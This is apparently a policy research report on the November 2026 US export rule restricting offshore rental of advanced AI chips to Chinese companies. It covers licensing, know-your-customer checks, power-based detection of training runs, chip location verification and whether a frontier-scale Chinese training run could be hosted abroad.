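
Some products may be hard to classify. A shopping assistant that discusses the weather with a customer before suggesting a jacket is partly a recommender system and partly a chatbot. It would be odd if adding recommendations to a chatbot were enough to avoid the license requirement, but a company with a large cluster at stake has a strong incentive to argue that it is.

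### Licenses for five countries

BIS now requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. It cited a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning someone might send the chips on to a forbidden buyer. Unlike section 744.24, this requirement applies whether or not a Chinese company will use the chips, so a Malaysian company that wants them for a local hospital also needs a license.

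The four Southeast Asian countries are an unsurprising choice. Brazil is more surprising, because none of the well-documented rentals is there.

American companies and their subsidiaries are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. Oracle can therefore keep stocking its own data centers in Johor without this license, but a British or Malaysian competitor would need one. The exemption doesn't cover section 744.24, so Oracle still needs a license if it wants new chips in Johor in order to rent a large cluster to ByteDance.

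The table shows how the two requirements fit together, assuming that the data center has no other Chinese customers.

| Example | License under section 744.24? | License because of the country? |
|---|---|---|
| An American cloud company sends 5,000 H100s to its data center in Malaysia for American customers | No | No, but the exporter must report the shipment |
| An American cloud company sends 5,000 H100s to its data center in Malaysia for ByteDance's chatbots | Yes | No, but the exporter must report the shipment |
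| A Malaysian neocloud imports 500 H100s for a local hospital | No | Yes |
| A Malaysian neocloud imports 5,000 H100s for Alibaba's language models | Yes | Yes |
| A Japanese company imports 5,000 H100s to Japan for Tencent's language models | Yes | No |
| A Japanese company imports 500 H100s to Japan for Tencent's language models | No | No |
| A Japanese company imports 5,000 H100s to Japan for TikTok's video recommendations | No | No |

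The new rule replaces the diffusion rule's worldwide license requirement with the older requirements for three groups of countries, which include China, Vietnam and the Gulf states, according to Morrison Foerster. Poland and Switzerland, which would have had import caps under the diffusion rule, are not among the five newly added countries. The new rule covers far fewer countries but is much stricter about Chinese tenants, wherever they rent.

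The Commerce Secretary may add a country to the list of five after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS has warned that it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status for the country under US export rules. It could also blacklist the companies involved. These threats are presumably meant to stop the business from moving to another country.

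The rule also makes it harder for some companies to have their own advanced chips made abroad. Chip factories and packaging companies must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data center chips unless they can show otherwise. BIS has removed some of the ways to rebut this presumption when the designer or its parent company is in a country to which such chips can't be exported without a license. Without that change, a company that lost access to rented Nvidia chips might have found it easier to replace them with chips it designed itself and had made in Taiwan.

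### What happens to chips already installed?

A data center that was providing Chinese companies with more than the threshold before November 19 must obtain a license within 90 days to continue, or "face future export restrictions". It doesn't have to disconnect those customers immediately.

The 90 days apply to data centers anywhere abroad that already serve Chinese companies. Chips already in transit when the rule took effect have a separate, conditional grace period of 30 days. A neocloud that had signed a contract with a Chinese tenant but had not yet received its chips generally can't rely on the 90 days to import them. Press reports have sometimes confused the 90-day provision with others. Johnson, for example, wrote incorrectly that it applies to companies with pending or ongoing chip sales, and that the new restrictions concern data centers in countries under a US arms embargo.

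As a penalty, BIS threatens to restrict what the data center can import later, but it does not plainly state that continuing the old service would itself be an offense. This may be because nothing resembling an export happens to the chips, which stay in the same building with the same owner and the same use. Calling a change of customer a "transfer" already stretches the word, and applying it to continued service for the same customer would stretch it further.

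The threat is still serious for most providers, because chips break down and a neocloud that can't buy Nvidia's next generation will gradually lose customers. The threat is less serious for a company that built one cluster for one Chinese tenant and has no plans to expand, especially if the tenant has already paid. Such a company might be tempted to let the deadline pass, though it would risk being added to the Entity List.

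The schedule is also tight. The provider has to obtain the license within 90 days, not just apply for it. BIS ordinarily has up to 90 days, not counting some delays, to resolve an application or refer it to the president. A provider that spent December tracing its customers' ownership could miss the deadline without doing anything wrong, unless BIS decides faster or grants more time.

The November rule goes well beyond BIS's May 31, 2026, guidance on shipments to Chinese-owned companies abroad. That guidance did not require data centers to stop using chips they already had or to cut off servicing, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

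### Were the earlier deployments legal?

In the rule, BIS also commented on the legal status of data centers that had already given Chinese companies remote access. Morrison Foerster called these statements "significant but contestable". Whether BIS is right matters because a provider that applies for a license to continue a rental must tell BIS about the rental. If BIS thinks the original chip shipment was illegal, the application could become evidence against the provider or its supplier.

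The best argument that some deployments were illegal starts from the headquarters test. BIS now describes that test as requiring a license to ship chips "for" entities with Chinese headquarters. The word "for" fits a cluster that a neocloud bought for a single Chinese tenant, especially if the tenant paid most of the price in advance. It fits less well if the tenant rents a tenth of a cluster that the neocloud would have built anyway.

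There is a strong case that the earlier deployments did not need licenses, starting with BIS's own 2009 letter. Wiley's lawyers conclude that, before the new rule, US export controls did not bar data centers from giving remote access to users in places where exporting the chips themselves required a license. Even FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that wants tighter controls and backs the Remote Access Security Act, argued in June that BIS had no authority to require a license when foreign companies trained models on American chips through the cloud. It is also hard to see why BIS would have written a new requirement and given existing data centers 90 days to comply if the earlier deployments had already needed licenses.

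The government's handling of the diffusion rule makes past requirements harder to determine. BIS introduced the headquarters test in 2023. In January 2025, the diffusion rule moved the test for the most powerful chips to a different section of the regulations, as part of the worldwide license requirement (CM Trade Law, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau*, 2026). When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule's new requirements, companies were unsure whether it had suspended the headquarters test too. BIS did not tell them until a year later that the test had remained in force.

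An exporter that shipped chips during that year could argue that it had no fair warning, a defense that American courts take seriously. The defense would be less convincing from a company that hid its Chinese customer, since a company has less reason to hide a deal it thinks is legal.

Most ordinary rentals before November 2026 were probably legal. Legality is less clear where a neocloud built and financed a cluster entirely around one Chinese tenant, as in some of the largest known deals. BIS would have the strongest case if the tenant also gained some control over the hardware, as Alibaba's subsidiary may have done when Megaspeed pledged equipment to it as security.

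### What is still unsettled?

BIS says it will review license applications under section 744.24 case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of refusal that still applies to sales of Nvidia's newest chips to China. In principle, BIS could let Alibaba rent Blackwell chips in Malaysia that it would almost certainly not let Alibaba buy. But under case-by-case review, BIS could approve anywhere from most applications to almost none, and companies will learn how strict it is only from its first decisions.

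The January 2026 policy on selling H200s to China, also a case-by-case policy, gives some idea of what BIS may ask for. As published in the Federal Register (2026), it requires the buyer to have strict procedures to prevent unauthorized remote access. The applicant must list any remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or several other countries, or who belong to companies based there, and an outside laboratory must check the chips before they leave the United States. A list of users would make even more sense for a rental, since remote access is the purpose of the deal.

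Comments are due by January 19, 2027, less than a month before the deadline for data centers with existing Chinese customers. BIS is unlikely to revise a rule of this length in that time, so these data centers will probably have to apply under the current text, even if BIS later changes the threshold or the definition of linked data centers.

BIS does not seem to have amended the rule by early December 2026, and it has some political support for keeping the rule strict. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, welcomed the rule as a way to close loopholes that China had exploited "for years" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Cloud companies will probably ask for a higher threshold or a narrower definition of linked data centers, and BIS could grant either without giving up the main requirement. Raising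 the threshold to 120 million TPP, for example, would let a data center rent about 7,600 H100s to Chinese customers, enough to repeat DeepSeek-V3's training in about 15 days.

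## Can cloud providers and regulators tell who is renting?

A cloud provider can usually find out who is renting a large cluster, because few customers can afford one. Regulators mostly see chip shipments, and they learn who is renting only if a provider, a journalist or an informant tells them. Identifying renters has become more important since the November 2026 rule, under which the need for a license depends on who a data center's customers are.

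Governments use know-your-customer (KYC) rules to close gaps of this kind. Under these rules, banks must check their customers' identities to prevent money laundering and terrorist financing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes how the same duty would work for computing. Providers would verify customers who wanted more than a set amount, keep records of what those customers used, and refuse large rentals to anyone they could not verify.

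### What would a provider have to find out?

The name on a contract is the easiest thing to check, but it may reveal little about who is renting. Nscale's Norwegian contract was with a Singapore company called Spring, and a provider had to look further to find ByteDance behind it. The provider also needs to know whether the customer will use the chips itself or rent them to others. If the customer rents them out, the provider has to ask the same questions about that customer's own customers.

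An early proposal, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), would have providers keep checking customers after the contract begins. Warning signs would include large data transfers to or from a country of concern, and apparent training by a customer that said it would only serve models to users. Providers would also warn one another about suspected evasion, since a customer could otherwise divide its work among several of them.

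Large cloud providers already have much of the information needed to tell who is renting. They collect customers' details for billing and monitor their own machines to keep them working, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). For small accounts, a provider may have only an email address and a payment card.

The rentals that matter for the November rule are large enough that a provider can reasonably spend a few days investigating the customer. At roughly $3.35 per chip-hour, the price in Alibaba's deal with Megaspeed, 200 GB300 chips, about the most a data center can rent to Chinese customers without a license, would cost about $480,000 a month.

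### The January 2024 proposal

BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed know-your-customer (KYC) duties for American cloud companies. The proposal carried out two executive orders, one from January 2021 about foreign hackers who rent American servers and one from October 2023 about AI. Its stated purpose was to stop malicious cyber activity, so it covered customers from every foreign country, not just those from China.

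Each provider would have had to collect every customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses. For foreign customers, it would also have had to verify the identity of the customer and its "beneficial owners", the individuals who owned at least 25% of it or exercised substantial control. These duties would have applied even to free trials. Providers could have designed their own methods, but they would have had to keep the records for two years after an account closed or was last used.

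The ownership test would have fit export controls poorly because it identifies individual people, while the headquarters test depends on where the ultimate parent company is based. A large listed company may have no individual shareholder who owns 25%.

American resellers would have had the same duties as other providers. A provider could have done business with a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran an equivalent identification program, and would have had to end the relationship within 30 days of receiving evidence that the reseller did not.

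However, the proposal had a large gap abroad. BIS did not count foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies as American providers, and it left out foreign neoclouds such as Megaspeed. The proposal would have covered ByteDance's reported rental from Oracle in the United States, but probably not a rental from an American company's Malaysian subsidiary.

#### Reports on training runs

A provider would also have had to tell BIS when it knew that a foreign customer's rental could lead to the training of a large model that might help with cyberattacks. BIS planned to define such models later, possibly by the amount of computation used. The 2023 executive order required developers themselves to report training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations.

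The report was due within 15 days. It had to identify the customer and its ultimate owner, and state where the training request came from, the expected start and end dates, the type of chip and the estimated number of operations. It also had to describe how the weights would be protected. The duty was only to report, so the customer could go ahead with the run.

A provider could have roughly estimated the number of operations in a training run from the contract. At 40% utilization, a customer would need about 32,000 H100s for 90 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. If the customer had rented 2,000, the provider could safely conclude that the run would fall far short. The provider would have learned much less from the contract if the customer was also renting from other companies.

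#### The objections, and what became of the proposal

BIS had asked for views in September 2021, before the proposal, and received 21 comments. Most commenters who addressed verification supported it, but some predicted that hackers would get around it. Others warned of substantial costs, or said that the threat of restrictions would drive foreign customers to foreign providers. BIS responded to the complaints about cost by offering exemptions to providers with good programs for preventing abuse.

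In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, supported the goal but argued that the proposed duties would be ineffective. In the case of Chinese AI companies, the most serious objection was probably the warning about foreign providers, because most of these companies' known rentals are from foreign companies or in data centers abroad. Stricter checks in the United States alone would have given them one more reason to rent elsewhere.

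In December 2024, The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) said the Commerce Department might still update the proposal before the end of the year. The government rescinded the 2023 executive order in January 2025, which removed the presidential instruction behind the training reports. The 2021 order had separately called for the identity checks, but they did not become law either. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed, not enacted.

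### Screening conditions in the January 2026 rule

BIS returned to customer screening in its January 2026 policy on selling H200s to China, which requires exporters to show how the Chinese buyer will control remote access. This arrangement is the reverse of offshore training, since the chips are in China and the remote users may be anywhere.

The exporter must describe the buyer's know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to BIS. These procedures must keep out military and military intelligence users, companies on the Entity List, and anyone working on missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The required list of remote users covers users in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, and companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of these places.

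If the buyer rents out the chips, it must promise not to transfer model weights trained on them to anyone not named in the license application, unless BIS agrees. It also may not give prohibited users remote access to a model trained on the chips. Without the second condition, a military laboratory could avoid a check of tenants by letting a civilian company train a model and then using it.

For a Chinese cloud company, a list of users in China would include nearly all of its customers. BIS would get many names but little help deciding which to investigate. The list also covers only the users the buyer intends to serve when the exporter applies, so it would become outdated as customers join and leave.

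BIS gets the information through an American exporter, which has to rely heavily on what the Chinese buyer tells it. BIS says it will routinely check the certifications. It expected about 100 more applications a year and 28.3 hours of additional paperwork, or about 17 minutes per application. That estimate is unlikely to include the time needed to investigate who owns a cloud company's customers.

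These conditions do not apply to chips for Chinese-owned companies outside China. BIS still presumes it will refuse license applications for those chips. If BIS asks for similar lists under the November rule, a Malaysian neocloud with three Chinese tenants will be much easier to check than a cloud company in China with thousands.

### What can a provider see without reading customers' data?

Cloud companies generally design their systems so that they cannot inspect a customer's code, data or model, but they can still observe a good deal without that access.

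| What the provider observes | What it can reveal | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster size and rental period | The largest training run the customer could carry out there | Whether the customer is training anything |
| Power use | Whether the chips are running steadily, as in a long training run | Whether another kind of job has the same pattern |
| Basic chip readings, such as temperature and memory use | Whether the work resembles training | What the model is for |
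| Network traffic | How much data moves, and to which addresses | What the data contains, and what travels on hard drives |
| Payment | Which company or bank account pays | Who controls the paying company |

Network records can be misleading. In the hard-drive case, the developer's 80 terabytes of training data arrived in suitcases, so almost none of it would have appeared in the data center's internet traffic.

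What a company can observe about the computing at a data center depends on its contract. A landlord that supplies only a hall and electricity can measure power use but has no access to the chips, while the neocloud that owns the servers can monitor both. For example, YTL could have seen how much electricity Megaspeed used in Johor without knowing that Alibaba was the customer.

#### Recognizing a training run

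Training is fairly easy to recognize if nobody is hiding it, because it draws steadier power than inference (*AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, 2026). In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo used a probe to measure the power going to a single Nvidia H200. Five-second recordings were enough to distinguish training from inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models not used to develop the method.

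Cloud companies can already read their chips' power use, temperature and memory use without a special probe. For *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took nine such readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip. Their software identified training with 98.2% accuracy without access to the customer's data or model. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the most difficult unfamiliar workloads, including disguised ones.

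These results are promising for providers that want to know what their tenants are doing, since a tenant normally can't alter the provider's readings. They are less useful against a dishonest provider, which could send a regulator false readings unless the chips themselves prevented it. The tests used at most eight chips at a time, far fewer than a large training run uses. The software also wrongly flagged about 3% of the runs that were not training. At that rate, a provider checking 1,000 non-training jobs would have about 30 false alarms to investigate.

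A regulator that does not trust the provider could meter the whole building's power supply. During training, the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a way to track that rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. In simulations, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of measurements, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

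Researchers also simulated operators who tried to hide the training. The most successful disguise evaded detection in up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but the detection method still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs over a full day. In small experiments, a run disguised this way needed 93% to 267% more computation to produce an equally good model, so a tenant would have to pay for roughly two to four times as many hours on scarce chips.

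Kimpson and colleagues used simulated power data, so the method still needs a test in a real data center. They also assumed that one job used 90% of the computing power behind the meter. That assumption fits a hall leased to a single Chinese developer, but not a building with dozens of tenants. Their method looks for a regular rhythm in power use, which other kinds of work can also produce.

#### How much does recognizing training help?

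The distinction between training and inference may become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the two are becoming more alike technically and that models can gain abilities from more computation after training. The November rule largely avoids this problem by counting both training and inference.

The exception for recommender systems creates a different problem, because a test that only separates training from inference can't distinguish a recommender system from a language model. Power measurements also can't identify the customer.

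### Where the checks can fail

#### Intermediaries

Shell companies mainly hide the customer from people outside the deal. In the best-documented cases, the provider seems to have known who its real customer was. Megaspeed's business depended on Alibaba, and the Malaysian data center in the hard-drive case asked its Chinese tenant to rent through a local company instead. Such providers would learn nothing new from a rule that only required them to identify their customers. The government would need them to report what they know, and some way to catch them if they lied.

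Honest suppliers further up the chain need help identifying buyers that are fronts for prohibited ones. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) report that exporters now check for this mostly by collecting documents. They recommend that exporters also use software that searches corporate records for hidden owners. They rate this as moderately effective and note that it screens buyers before a sale but does not monitor them afterward.

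#### Companies that move

A company can also change the result of the headquarters test by moving its headquarters. Opening a Singapore subsidiary is not enough. But if a Beijing startup moved its parent company, founders and main office to Singapore and left half of its researchers in Beijing, the test might no longer apply, even though the startup could do the same work with many of the same people.

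A provider could check where a company's managers work, where its money comes from and where its engineers log in, but it would still have to judge how far the company had really left China. Some founders will have moved for customers or investors, and treating every company with Chinese founders as Chinese would catch many that have left. BIS could reduce the uncertainty by publishing examples of moves that it does and does not accept.

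#### Providers outside American reach

The November rule applies to foreign providers, unlike the January 2024 proposal. BIS can fine a foreign company that resells chips illegally, but the Justice Department would usually have to get the company's managers extradited to prosecute them.

Violations are often harder to find than to punish. Nvidia sells chips through server makers and a few large distributors, which supply many small resellers around the world. Nvidia and the server makers are generally not responsible for what later buyers do unless they knew about it in advance. Avellar and Grunewald think tracing chips through foreign companies may be impractical without help from local governments. Neither Singapore nor Malaysia has promised such help with rentals.

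### How much can BIS check itself?

BIS has a small budget and outdated technology for the number of chips it is supposed to track. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald say even this would not fully meet its needs, so they favor methods that do not require many more officials.

The travel alone would be considerable. Visiting each of the 85 Southeast Asian data centers in the New York Times analysis twice a year would take 170 inspections, not counting sites in Europe, Japan or the Gulf.

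A visit also may not prove that the servers are still there. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors accused three men connected to the server maker Super Micro of showing inspectors non-working replicas in place of servers already sent to China. One allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Inspectors can guard against replicas by choosing machines at random and confirming that they work.

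Random checks can be small. If 5% of a data center's chips were missing, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁶⁰), whether the data center was supposed to hold 2,000 chips or 100,000. Instead of visiting, BIS could name a few chips by serial number and require the owner to send them to a US embassy within a day or two.

None of this would reveal an unlicensed rental, because the chips would all be in the right building. To detect one, Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing how much computing power a provider has given each customer. An auditor could compare contracts, payments and usage records with what the provider told BIS. They rate the idea as moderately effective but fairly intrusive, and nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls.

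Private auditors could do much of the inspecting if BIS accredited them, but no accreditation system exists. Auditors paid by the companies they inspect would have a reason to be lenient, so BIS would still have to check some of their work. Without audits, BIS will depend largely on license applications, and will learn most about the companies that are trying to comply.

### Can a chip prove where it is?

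Location verification measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server. The chip answers using a secret key that identifies it. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip from a server in Singapore takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometers away, which rules out China.

A slow response is much weaker evidence, because ordinary congestion or an indirect cable route can also cause delay. A regulator would treat it as a reason to look more closely.

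Researchers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own, reportedly starting with Blackwell chips. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the software would cost less than $1 million to develop, and a network of servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The upper figure is less than the about $15.2 million that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary agreed to pay for four racks of GB300s.

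The method works only after a chip is installed and connected to a network, so it can't track chips in a truck or warehouse. A skilled opponent could also interfere with the timing or take over a trusted server. Using more servers and keeping a register of where each chip belongs would make deception harder.

Location checks would help most with smuggling. If Megaspeed's chips had been able to report their location, investigators might already know whether any went to China. But the checks would not have revealed Alibaba's use of the chips over a network, because the chips would still have been in Malaysia.

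Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would have the Commerce Department require location verification for exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026. It does not specify which verification technique to use.

Opponents worry about security and sales. In August 2025 Nvidia argued that building backdoors or remote "kill switches" into chips would give hackers a weakness to exploit. China's internet regulator had just summoned the company over alleged security risks in the H20. Foreign buyers could well prefer a competitor's chips to ones that report their location to an American company.

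The security objection is stronger against a switch that disables a chip than against a timing check, which doesn't require the ability to shut a chip down. The commercial objection is harder to dismiss, because buyers may not trust that the software does only what Nvidia says. It would help to let outside experts inspect the code and to limit the software's reports to a chip's identity and approximate location.

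## Could a frontier-scale Chinese training run be hosted abroad?

Before November 2026, ByteDance or Alibaba could probably have carried out a training run abroad on the scale of the largest American ones. At least one campus in Malaysia seems to have had enough chips, renting them was generally legal, and both companies could have raised the money. No public evidence shows that either did so. A run of that size now requires a US license. Even without the license requirement, matching the American laboratories from abroad would get harder every year, because by 2030 their largest runs may need several gigawatts of power each.

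### How large are the largest American runs?

American developers seldom disclose the size of their training runs, so most figures are estimates from chip counts and electricity use. The largest known run on Epoch AI's list trained Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. That run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Newer runs are probably larger. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a LessWrong post, Nesov (2026) estimated that the largest runs behind the models of 2026 used about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and guessed that Anthropic's Mythos 5 came from one of them. The estimates below cover only pretraining. They assume that each run lasts three months at 40% utilization and uses 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast as 16-bit on most recent Nvidia chips.

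| Year of the model | Chips | Power for the chips | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 100,000 H100s | 150 megawatts | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| 2026 | 200,000 H100s | 300 megawatts | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| 2027 | About 400,000 GB200s | 1 gigawatt | 6 × 10²⁷ |
| 2028 | About 1.2 million GB200s | 3 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| 2029 | Rubin generation | 5 gigawatts | 8 × 10²⁸ |
| 2030 | Rubin generation | 7 gigawatts | 1 × 10²⁹ |

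The later rows depend on a guess that a leading developer will have 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027 and will use between a quarter and a third of its power for one run. Construction plans make the 2028 figure believable. Meta's Hyperion data center should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). A 90-day run using all of Hyperion in 8-bit arithmetic would total about 2.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

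The forecast for 2030 is much less certain. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Four more years at that rate would raise 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP to 8 × 10²⁹, eight times Nesov's figure.

The slower forecast is more believable. About a third of the growth since 2018 has come from longer runs, and Epoch AI thinks runs may stop getting longer after 2027. Removing that third, measured on a logarithmic scale, leaves growth of about threefold a year, close to Nesov's average. Rising costs also favor the slower forecast. At the rough price in Alibaba's deal with Megaspeed, $3.35 per chip-hour, a run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP on GB300s would cost about $600 million. Training costs have been rising 3.5-fold a year, and four more years at that rate would bring a single run to about $90 billion.

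### What fits in 100 megawatts?

A hall with 100 megawatts for its chips might hold 50,000 GB300s. Each performs 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilization for 90 days, the hall would perform:

50,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is nearly 80% of Grok 4's total, and the hall would reach 100% in 116 days.

The count of 50,000 chips is slightly high. SpaceX, which now owns xAI's data centers, reported in a stock market filing that 110,000 GB300s at its Colossus 2 site in Memphis draw 220 megawatts. That is 2 kilowatts each, or 50,000 chips per 100 megawatts. But Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that the same expansion added 251 megawatts, presumably because networking and other equipment also need power. At that rate, the hall would hold about 44,000 chips and perform 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

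*Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) gives the same peak speed for Nvidia's B300, the chip inside a GB300. The 40% utilization is a more doubtful assumption. DeepSeek's figures for its V3 model imply that each chip performed about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a third of its 16-bit peak. DeepSeek did much of that work in 8-bit arithmetic, and the same speed is only about a sixth of the chip's 8-bit peak. Utilization could be higher now, because DeepSeek's chips had slower connections than an ordinary H100 and software has improved since. Still, the 16-bit calculation at 40% is closer to what a Chinese developer has demonstrated, and the 8-bit calculation is better read as an upper limit.

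One gigawatt of GB300s, or 500,000 chips, would perform ten times as much, 3.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. That is about eight times Grok 4's training compute and three times Nesov's estimate for the largest training runs of 2026.

The same calculation works for real sites. Epoch AI estimates their size from satellite images, company statements and cooling equipment rather than by counting the chips.

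| Site | H100-equivalents | 90-day run, 16-bit | 90-day run, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle's site in Batam, Indonesia (72 megawatts) | 84,000 | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 5.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Hypothetical 100-megawatt hall | 125,000 | 3.9 × 10²⁶ | 7.8 × 10²⁶ |
| DayOne's Nusajaya campus in Johor (473 megawatts) | 584,000 | 1.8 × 10²⁷ | 3.6 × 10²⁷ |
| Hypothetical one-gigawatt site | 1.25 million | 3.9 × 10²⁷ | 7.8 × 10²⁷ |
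| Colossus 2 in Memphis (1,246 megawatts) | 1.48 million | 4.5 × 10²⁷ | 9.1 × 10²⁷ |

Epoch AI's *Oracle Batam* (2026) describes a site slightly smaller than the hypothetical hall, with about as much computing power per megawatt. The 96 megawatts that Megaspeed agreed to rent from YTL are a closer match.

According to Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026), the Nusajaya campus, which uses H100s and B300s, grew from 50 megawatts at the end of 2024 to 473 in October 2026. About 70% of its chips, running in 16-bit arithmetic, could complete Nesov's largest 2026 run in 90 days. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, Nusajaya is only about nine months behind the record.

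Nobody has publicly established who uses Nusajaya. Epoch AI does not know who owns the chips and names no tenant. ByteDance is a DayOne customer, but not the only one. The October figure also includes four buildings that looked mostly complete when Epoch AI last saw them in April. Epoch AI assumed they would be full of working chips by October.

### ByteDance's ten-trillion-parameter model

The best candidate for a Chinese run on this scale is a model that ByteDance was pretraining in August 2026. Three people told the Financial Times that it could have up to 10 trillion parameters, more than three times as many as Kimi K3, according to 凤凰网科技's *外媒：字节跳动训练10万亿参数超大模型 堪比Anthropic最先进系统* (2026) ("Foreign media: ByteDance is training a 10-trillion-parameter model comparable to Anthropic's most advanced system"). People in the industry guess that Mythos 5 has about 8 trillion. 凤凰网科技's summary of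 the Financial Times report does not give the training location.

Total parameter counts are a poor guide to the size of a training run, because large models use only some of their parameters for each token. Nesov assumes that the biggest American models of 2026 use about one in eight. At that ratio, a 10-trillion-parameter model has about 1.3 trillion active parameters. Training it on 160 trillion tokens would take about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP (6 × 1.3 trillion × 160 trillion).

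Chinese developers tend to use a smaller fraction of a model's parameters for each token, which Nesov attributes partly to their shortage of computing power. If ByteDance's model uses one parameter in thirty and is trained on 80 trillion tokens, training needs only 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The hypothetical 100-megawatt hall could do that in five or six weeks. The more demanding version would take the same hall about ten months in 16-bit arithmetic, or five at the 8-bit limit.

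Pretraining usually takes three to six months, so ByteDance would finish between about November 2026 and February 2027. If it is using a foreign data center, the operator has until February 17 to obtain a license, so the grace period in the November rule may be just long enough for the run to finish.

### Does a large run need one building?

A developer can split pretraining among several data centers if very fast links connect them. Google trained Gemini Ultra across more than one site in 2023, and *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) still called Google the master of the technique. Google has an unusual advantage because it owns its fiber network.

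The usual way to split a training run across sites is to give each site a complete copy of the model and a different share of the training data. After every step, the sites combine the changes they have calculated. For a model the size of Kimi K3, they would exchange about 5.6 terabytes per step. If a step takes 20 seconds, the link needs to carry at least 2.2 terabits per second. That is more than 200 times the capacity of a 10-gigabit connection, which would be ample for downloading the finished model.

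A single pair of modern optical fibers can carry tens of terabits per second. Two campuses in Johor could therefore share a training run, and so could Nusajaya and Oracle's site in Batam, roughly 60 kilometers away. Someone would have to lease or lay the fiber, and the developer would have to persuade two operators to cooperate. Combining a cluster in Malaysia with one in Norway would be much harder, because it would take several terabits per second of undersea cable capacity for months.

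Developers can reduce the traffic by letting each site train alone for many steps before combining results. The sites' copies of the model diverge in the meantime, and there is little public evidence about how much this reduces quality in a frontier-scale run.

A data center at one address is also not necessarily a single cluster. Epoch AI treats buildings less than about 10 kilometers apart as one data center and warns that they "may or may not be networked together". It is unknown whether the Nusajaya campus is networked as one cluster. If it consists of ten separate buildings, each with its own tenant, the largest run there would be a tenth of the figure in the table.

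### Keeping the chips for long enough

A developer needs the same chips continuously for the whole run, so it can't rely on capacity that other customers leave idle. Continuous access was one of the easier conditions to meet offshore, because neoclouds built whole clusters for single tenants.

The Megaspeed records include two deposits from March 2025 by Alibaba's subsidiary, covering 1,055 modules. If each module was a rack of 72 chips, they contained about 76,000 chips, which could perform 5.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, more than was used to train Grok 4. However, the modules may have been for several sites, and it is unclear whether they were all delivered.

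The bigger worry is losing the cluster partway through a run. DayOne gave itself 90 days to end its relationship with Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, and the November rule gave data centers with existing Chinese customers the same period. That might be just long enough to finish a 90-day run, but not a six-month one.

American laboratories also accept some risk of losing rented clusters. Anthropic rents chips from SpaceX under a contract that either side can end on 90 days' notice after the first three months, according to *xAI's Colossus Cluster*. Anthropic could look for a replacement anywhere, but a Chinese developer that loses a cluster because the US government has intervened will probably find that other providers have the same problem.

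Saving a training run's progress is easier than finding somewhere to continue it. Even a full checkpoint of a 10-trillion-parameter model, perhaps 140 terabytes, takes only about 31 hours to copy at 10 gigabits per second. The developer would then need tens of thousands of similar chips to resume training, and few providers had that many free in 2026.

### Power, chips and money

#### Electricity

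Epoch AI estimates that a data center with a gigawatt of chips needs an extra 20% to 50% from the grid to power cooling and other equipment. A site on this scale takes about two years to build.

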